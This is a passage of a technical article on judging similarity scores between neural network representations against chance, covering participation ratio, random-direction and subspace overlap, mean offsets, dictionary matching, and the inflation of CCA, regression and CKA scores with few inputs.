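# Effective dimensionality and chance overlap when comparing representation directions across neural networks

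## What is compared when directions from two networks are compared

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. For example, harmful requests lie further along one direction than harmless ones, and similar directions exist for sentiment and truthfulness. To find out whether two networks represent a concept in the same way, researchers compute a similarity score between two directions or between two whole sets of activations. The score that networks with nothing in common would get by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use and how many inputs are compared.

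Suppose two concept directions have a cosine of 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. If activations spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, random pairs of directions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size, so 0.3 would need an explanation other than chance. If activations spread evenly over ten dimensions, the typical size is about 0.32, so 0.3 is ordinary. The number of units in a layer does not determine how many dimensions the activations effectively spread over. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 4,096 units per layer, but Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that its activations effectively spread over about ten dimensions at the control token that ends the prompt. At the last token of the request itself, they effectively spread over 97, which would make 0.3 about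 three times the random level. The evidence comes from a single research programme and a few hundred texts, though three other open models gave similarly low values at the corresponding token, between 8.6 and 14.7.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

The activations for n inputs at one layer and one token position form a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the network's representation at that layer. The number of columns, d, is the ambient dimension.

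The simplest way to get a direction out of X is to take a difference of means. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with alarming words in both groups. For example, a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. Subtracting the average activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones, and scaling the result to length one, gives a "safety direction". The alternative is to train a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation x as w·x + b, and use its fitted weights w, also scaled to length one, as the direction.

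The choice between differences of means and probe weights matters because the two methods differ in how reproducible their directions are. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports the agreement between directions built from separate halves of the same data. In one English case, differences of means agreed at 0.877 and probe weights at 0.676; in one Yoruba case, the values were 0.105 and −0.016. If a direction cannot be recovered from a second half of the data in the same network, it is unlikely to be found in another network, so a low score between networks may reflect noisy estimation rather than a real difference.

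For two directions u and v the cosine is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Some concepts need several directions at once, and these span a subspace. Principal angles extend the cosine to this case. Take the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, then the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and continue until the dimensions run out. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. A common summary is their mean square,

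overlap(U, V) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k,

where ‖M‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. With k = 10, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gives about 0.19 for sentiment and political content, and about 0.34 for sentiment and depression. Whether 0.34 is a lot is the same puzzle as the cosine of 0.3.

### Effective dimensionality and the participation ratio

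Subtract from each column of X its mean, and compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1), which records how every pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes along which the activations vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues into one number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If a layer of four units has eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 4, so PR = 16/4 = 4, which means the activations use all four dimensions equally. If the eigenvalues are (9, 1, 0, 0), the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 82, so PR = 100/82 ≈ 1.22. Two dimensions carry variance in this case, but PR is close to 1 because one of them carries nine tenths of it. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same constant doesn't change PR.

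Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. For D equal eigenvalues, the ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the rank of the matrix by one. Other measures give more weight to the tail of small eigenvalues. Centring the columns matters because the shared mean can otherwise dominate the spectrum, as it does in the text embeddings that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examines.

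The name is also used for a different quantity. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies the same formula to the squared coordinates of a single concept vector and obtains medians in the hundreds at middle layers. That number measures how many units one direction is spread across. Chance overlap depends on how many dimensions the activations fill, which this number does not measure.

### Why a cosine between separately trained networks has no meaning by itself

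The cosine between directions from two networks often cannot be computed, because a dot product requires vectors with the same number of entries. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 units per layer, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584. Even when the widths match, the cosine is not meaningful, since unit 12 of one network has no relation to unit 12 of another.

A short piece of algebra, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, shows how much freedom there is. Write a block of a network as F(x) = σ(xA)B: it multiplies the activation x, here a row vector, by input weights A, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by output weights B. Now choose any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, any rotation or reflection, for which QQᵀ is the identity. Replace x by xQ, A by QᵀA and B by BQ. The new block computes σ(xQQᵀA)BQ = σ(xA)BQ = F(x)Q. The rotation cancels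 before the nonlinear step and returns after it, so the next block can receive the same treatment. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, one can rotate the activations between all the blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and leave its output unchanged. (One common normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean across units and so breaks the symmetry under arbitrary rotations.)

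A network and its rotated copy behave identically but store the same concept along different directions. In two dimensions, if the original's concept direction is (1, 0), a copy rotated by 90 degrees has it at (0, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is 0. A rotation of about 72.5 degrees gives a cosine of 0.3. Other rotations can give any value from −1 to 1 without changing the network's behavior.

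*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that training always settles on the same coordinates. If the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction, as with ordinary random Gaussian weights, then applying a fixed rotation to the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. Real language models do have some special units, but nothing makes their positions correspond across models. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, the unit with the most variance is number 458 in Qwen and number 788 in Llama.

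### Three routes to a comparison

**Shared coordinates.** Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new data, so the tuned copy starts from its parent's coordinates. Directions from two copies of one base model can therefore be compared directly by cosine. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) extracts a harmful-behaviour direction from each fine-tuned model and computes the cosine for every pair of models at every layer. Tsatsos traced the safety direction from four base models into two successors each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning text from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and found that it turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82).

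A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a raw cosine. In one of these model families, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data were split. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate of both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for that coordinate before comparing them.

**A fitted map.** For networks that share no history, one can estimate the missing relation between coordinates. Run both on the same inputs, the anchors, and let X and Y be the two centred representations, first brought to the same width. Orthogonal Procrustes is the problem of finding the rotation or reflection that carries the one closest to the other:

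Q* = the orthogonal Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖.

Only one term of the expanded square depends on Q, namely the sum of the products of matching entries in XQ and Y. This sum is largest at Q* = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. A direction u in the first network, written as a row vector, then becomes uQ* in the second network's coordinates, so its cosine with a direction in the second network is meaningful.

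A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million free parameters, so it will match the anchors it was fitted on whether or not the networks have much in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by fitting the map on one set of inputs and scoring it on another. It first reduces each representation to its leading principal components and whitens it, rescaling every component to equal variance. The step from one concept to another (from cat to dog, for instance) then had a mean cosine of 0.91 across pairs of language models, 0.73 across pairs of vision models, and 0.49 across pairs of one vision and one language model. For displacements between individual inputs, networks with random weights scored close to zero, so the map alone does not produce the agreement. Whitening also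 changes the chance level, because it makes the eigenvalues equal on the inputs used to compute it and so raises the participation ratio there to the number of components kept.

**Scores over shared inputs.** It is also possible to avoid matching coordinates altogether. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, starts from the table of similarities that each network assigns to all pairs of inputs. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ have n rows and n columns whatever the widths of the layers, and linear CKA is the cosine between them, read as two long lists of numbers. For centred X and Y it equals

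CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either representation, or multiplying it by a constant, has no effect, so the rotated twin above would score exactly 1 against its original.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum of units in the other:

ρ₁ = the maximum over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb).

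After finding the most correlated pair of directions, one from each network, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. The usual score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some axes and shrink others. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights could undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to scale, and that a score unaffected by all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

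Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, but the subspaces lie in a space with one axis per input. Dimension therefore has opposite effects in the two settings: directions overlap by chance when activations use few dimensions, while whole representations look similar by chance when they have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. CKA and CCA also do not measure whether two networks agree on any single concept. Axes of large variance dominate the similarities that enter CKA, so two networks could score high on it while disagreeing about a concept that accounts for little variance.

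### Chance, generic and specific overlap

Every method of comparison produces a score that has to be judged against a null, the distribution the score would have if the claimed relation were absent. In practice, researchers build a null by repeatedly breaking the relation and recomputing the score. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses two nulls, one made by shuffling the labels before building the direction and the other by replacing the direction with a random vector. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the observed statistic was 0.138, while 95 per cent of the random vectors gave values between −0.080 and 0.052. The observed value is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even though it looks small.

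The explanations a null can rule out depend on which properties of the data it preserves. An isotropic null, the simplest measure of chance overlap, draws random directions uniformly from the ambient space. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares random vectors with directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal and finds cosines that cluster tightly around zero. A covariance-matched null draws directions with the same covariance as the real activations, so it accounts for the possibility that the activations use only a few dimensions. A permutation null shuffles the labels across inputs, or the pairing of rows between the two representations.

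Scores can also beat chance for reasons unrelated to the concept. This is called generic overlap, and a difference between two networks' average activations is enough to produce it. Shang and colleagues compared the offset between two networks' activations on one input with the offset on another input. The cosines were between 0.87 and 0.96, even for networks with random weights. Within one network, a single outlier unit can also produce generic overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, where one unit holds 59 per cent of the variance, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.90 between two distinct moral directions, but covariance-matched random directions reached 0.995 at their 95th percentile. An outlier this large also pushes the participation ratio towards 1, which makes chance and generic overlap harder to distinguish. With a null so close to the maximum cosine of 1, hardly any result could count as evidence.

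Only overlap beyond what a suitable null comparison produces can be attributed to the concept or structure claimed. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives an example, although it compares shifts in the models' output probabilities over a common vocabulary, not hidden activations. The leading six-dimensional subspaces of different model families overlapped at 0.698. Shuffling the words reduced this to 0.025, so by that baseline nearly all of the overlap was specific. A stricter null, which kept the size of each word's shift and randomised only its direction, still produced 0.636. That left a specific part of 0.063, about 9 per cent of the raw score.

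Real directions for other concepts can also serve as a null. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. In the models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text, most of these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. The safety directions before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of at least 0.82, which is far above chance, but this reflects how much of its parent's geometry a fine-tuned model keeps in general. It is not evidence that training treated safety differently from other concepts.

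## How much random directions and subspaces overlap

Two unrelated directions are rarely exactly orthogonal. If both are expressed in the same coordinates, either from the start or after a fitted map, a short calculation gives the typical size of their cosine.

### Directions that favour no part of the space

Draw two unit vectors u and v at random from a d-dimensional space in which every direction is equally likely. Rotating both together leaves their cosine unchanged, so we can turn the axes until u is (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of v. Its mean is 0, because v and −v are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must therefore be 1/d. Hence

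E[cos²] = 1/d,

and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, obtain the same variance and show that (1 + cos)/2 follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. They drew 1,000 random vectors at each of a range of dimensions up to 1,000, and the variance of the cosines followed 1/d almost perfectly. Under this distribution, 5 per cent of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions have an absolute cosine above 0.031. In ten dimensions, the same threshold is 0.60, and more than a third of random pairs exceed 0.3.

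Some papers use the average absolute cosine as the baseline instead of the standard deviation, 1/√d. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, gives the average as √(2/(πd)), or about 0.0125 for d = 4,096. This is about a fifth lower than the standard deviation, so the choice matters little.

### Directions that share a few dominant dimensions

Activations do not spread evenly. Let a and b be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. Averaging first over b and then over a gives

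E[(a·b)²] = E[aᵀΣ₂a] = tr(Σ₁Σ₂),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expected squared lengths of a and b are trΣ₁ and trΣ₂. If the vectors vary little in length, we can put these expected values in the denominator of the squared cosine:

typical cos² ≈ tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (trΣ₁ · trΣ₂).

When both covariances equal Σ, the right-hand side is tr(Σ²)/(trΣ)², the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of their sum. This equals 1/PR, so the typical cosine is 1/√PR. For a participation ratio of 10, that is 0.32, however many units the layer has. Smith and colleagues derive the result for equal covariances without assuming the vectors are Gaussian. They don't state the formula for two different covariances, which extends their result by the same steps.

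The extension shows when a low participation ratio raises chance overlap. Suppose a has the covariance of real activations and b is isotropic, so that Σ₂ is the identity matrix. The formula then gives trΣ₁/(trΣ₁ · d) = 1/d, whatever Σ₁ is. A null that replaces only one of the two directions with an isotropic random vector will therefore produce cosines of about 1/√d even if the activations use only ten dimensions, and it will make many real cosines look well above chance.

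Low effective dimensionality raises the chance overlap between directions from two networks only if something, such as a common training history or a fitted map, has aligned their dominant axes. If the variance in Σ₁ and Σ₂ lies along perpendicular axes, the typical cosine is 0. In general, the typical squared cosine is at most 1/√(PR₁ · PR₂), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If a random rotation separates the coordinates of two networks of equal width, the squared cosine averaged over all rotations is again 1/d.

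The chance level depends on the covariance of the random concept directions, which depends on how they are fitted. When labels are assigned to inputs at random, the difference of means has a covariance proportional to Σ, the covariance of the activations, so 1/√PR is the right chance level for differences of means. The weights of a linear probe can have a different covariance. If the probe is fitted by linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, random labels give weights with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹. This covariance is largest along the axes where the activations vary least, and the chance level then depends on the participation ratio of Σ⁻¹. Between a difference of means and a set of discriminant weights, the typical squared cosine is d/(trΣ · trΣ⁻¹), which never exceeds 1/d. These results are derived for idealised cases, and most probes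 use some regularisation that puts them in between. The safest null comes from rerunning the same fitting procedure on shuffled labels.

In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-70B for properties of the chemical elements, such as atomic number and group, and computed the cosine between the weights for different properties at each layer. To judge these cosines, they sampled random vectors with as many dimensions as the layer, a little over 8,000, and treated cosines outside a 99.9 per cent interval as meaningful. The formula in their appendix gives an interval for an average cosine, which is narrower than the interval for a single cosine, about −0.036 to 0.036. A more serious problem is that the activations came from prompts about 50 elements in 11 templates. These activations are unlikely to spread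 evenly over 8,000 dimensions, so cosines between probes for unrelated properties could well fall outside the interval too. The cosines may still reflect related knowledge, but comparing them with these random vectors cannot establish that they do.

Even training a network towards isotropy does not justify using the isotropic null. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) examines image encoders trained with SIGReg, which penalizes embeddings for departing from an isotropic Gaussian distribution. The participation ratio of their 64-dimensional embeddings stayed low throughout training.

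### Where 1/√PR is a poor approximation

The derivation replaced squared lengths with their averages. For Gaussian vectors, the variance of the squared length is 2tr(Σ²), which is a fraction 2/PR of the squared mean. This agrees with *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, which gives a mean of d and a variance of 2d for the isotropic case, where PR = d. The standard deviation of the squared length is therefore about 2 per cent of the mean when PR is 4,096 and about 45 per cent when PR is 10, so the approximation is least accurate at low PR, where chance overlap is largest.

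Smith and colleagues therefore require that no single eigenvalue account for much of the total. They tested the formula on Gaussian vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with eigenvalues drawn from gamma distributions. Predicted and observed variances correlated at 0.9995, with the largest deviations at 100 dimensions. But most of their settings imply participation ratios in the tens or hundreds, so the test is weak evidence that the formula holds when the ratio is near ten.

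The approximation 1/√PR for the typical cosine is exact when ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For two dimensions with variances 9 and 1, PR is 1.22 and the approximation gives 0.91, while the true value for Gaussian vectors is 0.79. If one axis has 32 per cent of the variance and the rest is spread over a very long tail of small eigenvalues, PR can also be 10, but the typical cosine is about 0.23 instead of 0.32. The approximation is too high in both uneven cases, which makes it a cautious baseline, but the error is not small.

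If every vector is scaled to length one before computing the matrices of average products, M₁ = E[aaᵀ] and M₂ = E[bbᵀ], the expected squared cosine is exactly tr(M₁M₂), with no need to approximate the lengths. This gives only the typical size of the cosine. Two spectra with the same participation ratio can produce very different proportions of extreme cosines, so a percentile has to come from simulation.

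### The effect of an uncentred mean

So far the vectors had mean zero. If they share a mean μ instead, the average cosine is no longer 0. Smith and colleagues give it as

E[cos] ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + trΣ).

A nonzero mean adds a constant positive offset to the average cosine, and this offset is unrelated to dimensionality. A perfectly round cloud of points can have an average cosine near 1 if it lies far from the origin. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) rejects the average cosine as a measure of how evenly embeddings spread, because subtracting the mean brings it to 0 whatever the shape of the cloud.

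Averaging over tokens strengthens the offset. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, study the common practice of representing a text by the mean of its token activations. Each token's activation is modelled as a shared vector μ plus independent noise of variance σ² in every dimension. Averaging n tokens leaves μ as it was but divides the noise variance by n. For texts of m and n tokens,

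E[cos] ≈ 1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)], with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖².

For m = n, this agrees with the formula of Smith and colleagues once trΣ is divided by n. Mitra and Kumar simulated "texts" with no content, using vectors with d = 4,096, σ = 1 and a shared mean of length 10, so ρ is about 41. The formula gives an expected cosine of only 0.02 between two single tokens, 0.71 between two averages over 100 tokens, and 0.79 between an average over 100 tokens and an average over 333.

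The same mechanism could explain why some researchers concluded that real models trained on code process other programming languages through Python. They had found that averaged activations for those languages were closer to those for Python than to one another. On 164 programming problems, each solved in four languages, Mitra and Kumar found that the ratio of text lengths alone accounted for 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in this closeness, depending on the model. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens they had in common explained almost no additional variance. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, length accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in English–French similarity and 33 per cent in English–German.

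These regressions show that length is a serious confound, though they do not prove that it is the only factor. Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that the length effect disappears when the shared mean is either absent or overwhelming, because the expected cosine is then 0 or 1, respectively, at every length. This contradicts their prediction that the effect grows as the shared mean becomes stronger. A weak length effect, such as the one they report for averaged text activations in the image–text model CLIP, could therefore reflect either a weak shared mean or a very strong one.

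They recommend replacing the cosine with CKA, which also has a chance level that depends on the number of inputs. For directions, subtracting the mean is usually enough. A difference of means does this automatically, since anything common to both classes cancels. For instance, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such differences in the embeddings of search models. One leads from human-written passages to machine-written versions of them, and the other from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. The two are aligned, and an offset common to all passages cannot be the reason.

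### Random subspaces

Suppose random directions are spread evenly over D dimensions, and consider a fixed subspace of k dimensions. If the axes are chosen so that the first k span the subspace, the squared length of a random unit vector's projection onto it is the sum of the vector's first k squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has expected value 1/D, so the projection has an expected squared length of k/D and a typical length of about √(k/D).

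Xu uses this calculation in a study of small transformers learning modular arithmetic. The space is that of the network's 290,000 or so weights, not its activations, but the geometry is the same. Xu found the few directions along which the attention weights moved most during training, then tested whether the curvature of the training loss lies inside or outside the subspace they span. To detect curvature, Xu swapped the order of two training steps and recorded how the resulting weights differed. Almost all of this difference lay outside the subspace (a fraction of about 1.000 by length). Dimension alone explains this, because a random vector in a space this large would have about 0.99996 of its length outside any 24-dimensional subspace. Xu therefore compared the small part inside the subspace with the part inside random subspaces of the same size. It was 1.8 to 2.9 times larger, so the subspace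 contains more of the curvature than expected by chance.

For two random subspaces of k and m dimensions, apply the same argument to each of the k perpendicular unit vectors that span the first. Each has an expected squared length of m/D inside the second, so

E[‖UᵀV‖²] = km/D.

Dividing by k gives the overlap score of the previous section, with an expected value of m/D. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) measured this overlap in real weight matrices in *Flag Varieties*. Each attention head, the transformer component that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, reads from a subspace of the layer's activation space. In GPT-2 small these subspaces have 64 of the 768 dimensions, so unrelated subspaces should overlap by 64/768 = 0.083. The score was 0.083 with random weights and 0.188 in the trained model. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.100, against an expected 0.031.

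Xiao and colleagues conclude that the excess was learned and does not follow from dimensionality. The untrained network had the same ambient dimension, so ambient dimension can't explain the excess, but the comparison doesn't show what the excess consists of. Random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 64/340 = 0.188 on average if they all lay within the same 340 dimensions. For Llama, the corresponding number is 640 out of 2,048 dimensions. The scores are therefore equally compatible with heads that resemble one another in detail and heads that merely leave the same part of the space unused.

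The overlap of 0.34 between the sentiment and depression subspaces in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* can be read in the same way. Each subspace has ten dimensions, so the chance overlap would be 10/4,096, or 0.002, in a layer with 4,096 evenly used dimensions, and 0.34 in one with 29. The participation ratio (PR) is not a safe substitute for D in this formula. With m = 20 and PR = 10, for example, it would give an impossible overlap of 2. Once the subspaces have nearly as many dimensions as the participation ratio, the small eigenvalues determine the chance overlap, and estimating it requires simulating subspaces from the full covariance.

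### Dimensions that two subspaces must share

Large subspaces do more than overlap by chance: they are forced to have directions in common. The vectors that can be written as a sum of one vector from U and one from V form a space of dimension k + m − dim(U∩V). This cannot exceed D, so

dim(U∩V) ≥ k + m − D.

Two 60-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space must share at least 20 dimensions, and random ones share exactly 20. The expected overlap score of random ones is 60/100 = 0.6. The shared dimensions contribute 20/60, or about 0.33, and the other 40 dimensions of each subspace contribute the rest through partial alignment. Finding 20 shared dimensions between two such subspaces therefore gives no information about the two networks.

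Xiao and colleagues prove that the dimension of the intersection is the only measure of the relative position of two subspaces that stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates. But it counts only directions that the subspaces share exactly, so it misses directions that are close but not identical. For attention heads, they used the graded overlap score instead, because the dimensions of the heads in each layer add up to the full width of the layer (12 × 64 = 768 in GPT-2) and counting dimensions would no longer distinguish anything.

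The count is exact for rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but it does not carry over to effective dimensionality. A space with a participation ratio of 100 may have some variance in 4,096 dimensions, where two 60-dimensional subspaces can easily have no direction in common. For example, four axes with variances 10, 10, 0.1 and 0.1 have rank 4 but a participation ratio of 2.04. If the space had only two dimensions, any two planes in it would coincide. With four, one plane can be spanned by the first axis plus a tenth of the third and the second axis plus a tenth of the fourth, and another plane by the same combinations with the tenths subtracted. These planes have no direction in common, as the count 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 allows, but both of their principal angles have a cosine of 0.98. One should expect close alignment of this kind when effective dimensionality is low, but the inequality does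 not guarantee any alignment.

### The best match among many candidates

All these chance levels assume that the researcher chose the two directions before looking at their cosine. Often one direction is compared with many and only the best match is reported. By the Beta distribution above, a random direction in D evenly filled dimensions has a squared cosine greater than c² with a fixed direction with a probability of roughly (1 − c²)^((D−1)/2), leaving out a factor that changes slowly. Among M independent candidates, about one will pass the level at which this probability equals 1/M. Solving for c² gives

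largest cos² ≈ 1 − M^(−2/(D−1)).

This is also an unpublished derivation from the published distribution. The last column of the following table shows its values for M = 16,384.

| Evenly filled dimensions (D) | Typical cosine | Exceeded by 5% of random pairs | Best of 16,384 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
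| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.07 |

The omitted factor makes the last column slightly too high. With the exact probabilities, the best match is about 0.53 in 50 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096.

The main application is to dictionaries of learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which often has many thousands of entries. To test whether two networks have learned the same features, one can map their dictionaries into common coordinates and find, for each feature in the first, the most similar feature in the second. If the activations effectively fill 50 dimensions, even a feature with no counterpart will have a best match with a cosine above 0.5. Averaging the best matches over the whole dictionary does not remove this effect, because each term is already a maximum. Reporting only the single best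 pair inflates the similarity further. With 16,384 features on each side there are about 268 million pairs, and the formula gives a top cosine of 0.74 in 50 dimensions and 0.10 in 4,096.

Real dictionaries differ from this calculation in two ways. Their entries are not independent, and near-duplicates reduce the effective number of candidates. Their entries also fill the dimensions unevenly, which makes the participation ratio a poor substitute for D when estimating the best match. With ten equal eigenvalues, the participation ratio is 10 and the best of 16,384 matches is above 0.9. The spectrum described earlier, with 32 per cent of the variance on one axis and the rest in a long tail, also has a participation ratio of 10. But a typical feature's best match there would be only about 0.4, because most of the feature lies in the tail, where hardly any candidate points the same way.

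The random baselines in Xu and in Xiao and colleagues do not cover this situation because neither involves a search over candidates. A baseline for dictionary matching has to repeat the same matching procedure with one dictionary replaced by equally many random directions that have the same covariance. Researchers can then compare the best matches from this run with the original ones.

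## How few inputs make unrelated networks look alike

Similarity scores computed over shared inputs treat each unit as a point in a space with one axis per input. With n inputs, subtracting each unit's mean leaves n − 1 dimensions. If both layers have many units and there are few inputs, the two sets of points have little room to differ, so even unrelated networks get high scores.

### Perfect correlations between unrelated layers

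Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the subspaces that the two sets of units span in this input space. The rule for dimensions that two subspaces must share applies here with D = n − 1. If the centred representations have ranks dX and dY, they share at least

dX + dY − (n − 1)

dimensions. A shared dimension is a pattern across the inputs that each network can reproduce exactly as a weighted sum of its units, so it gives a canonical correlation of 1. For n = 1,000 and two layers of 768 units, the count is 768 + 768 − 999 = 537. CCA returns at least 537 perfect correlations out of 768 even if both matrices contain only random numbers.

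The other 231 correlations are also above zero. Two random 768-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space have an expected overlap score (the mean squared canonical correlation) of 768/999, or about 0.77. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 15,000 inputs. Even when the average is low, individual correlations can be large by chance. With 50 units per network and 1,000 inputs, the mean square is 0.05, but the largest correlation is about 0.44, according to a standard result of random matrix theory.

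These numbers depend on rank, not effective dimensionality, because CCA ignores the scale of each axis. A layer with a participation ratio (PR) of 10 still produces the 537 perfect correlations if its rank is 768.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, computed CCA scores for independent random matrices of many sizes. The mean correlation peaked where the number of units, d, was close to the number of inputs, n, then fell roughly as n/d. It fell because at most n − 1 correlations can differ from zero, so the average over all d units drops as d grows, even though each of those n − 1 correlations is perfect. The lower scores therefore don't mean that CCA becomes reliable again for very wide layers. PWCCA, a variant that weights the correlations by the size of the corresponding activation patterns, stayed near its maximum.

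Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) avoids the problem by first reducing each representation to its leading principal components. Using 20 components per network and 1,000 inputs doesn't force any perfect correlations, and the mean squared correlation expected by chance is 0.02. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the chance level of SVCCA hardly changed with layer width because the number of components was fixed. If a researcher instead keeps enough components to explain, say, 99 per cent of the variance, the number of components and the chance level both rise with the dimensionality of the data.

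SVCCA cannot detect agreement or disagreement in the components it drops. Gröger and colleagues describe these components as noise, but a network may still use a low-variance direction, since the next layer's weights can amplify it.

### Regression with as many predictors as inputs

Another common approach is to predict one network's activations from the other's by linear regression. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, define the resulting score, linear predictivity, as

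r² = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖² = ‖PY‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where P projects onto the subspace spanned by the columns of X. Once X has n − 1 independent centred columns, this subspace contains every possible centred pattern over the inputs. The projection then leaves Y unchanged and r² = 1, whatever Y is. The regression would fit a column of coin tosses just as well.

With fewer predictors, the fit is partial but still inflated. A k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/(n − 1) of the squared length of an unrelated pattern, so 768 unrelated predictors "explain" 77 per cent of the variance over 1,000 inputs. CCA gives the same figure, but here it holds even when Y is a single unit.

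Ridge regression reduces the inflation by adding a penalty ρ on large weights. It multiplies the fit along each principal axis of X by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the sum of squares of X along that axis. Axes with λ far below ρ then contribute almost nothing, but a very small penalty barely lowers the chance level. Qian and Pehlevan add a small penalty for numerical stability, not to reduce the inflation. Scoring the regression on inputs it was not fitted to is a more direct safeguard, as it is for fitted maps.

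### The chance level of CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between two n × n tables of similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Its chance level follows from the size of the entries in these tables. Suppose the inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, the networks are unrelated, and each representation is scaled so that the eigenvalues of its covariance sum to 1.

Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, which is close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated inputs. It has mean zero and a mean square of 1/PR, by the same calculation as for random directions. The squared entries of XXᵀ therefore add up to about

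n + n²/PRx = n(1 + n/PRx),

and likewise for Y. Now multiply matching entries of the two tables and add up the products. The diagonal contributes about n, while the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. Dividing by the lengths of the two tables gives

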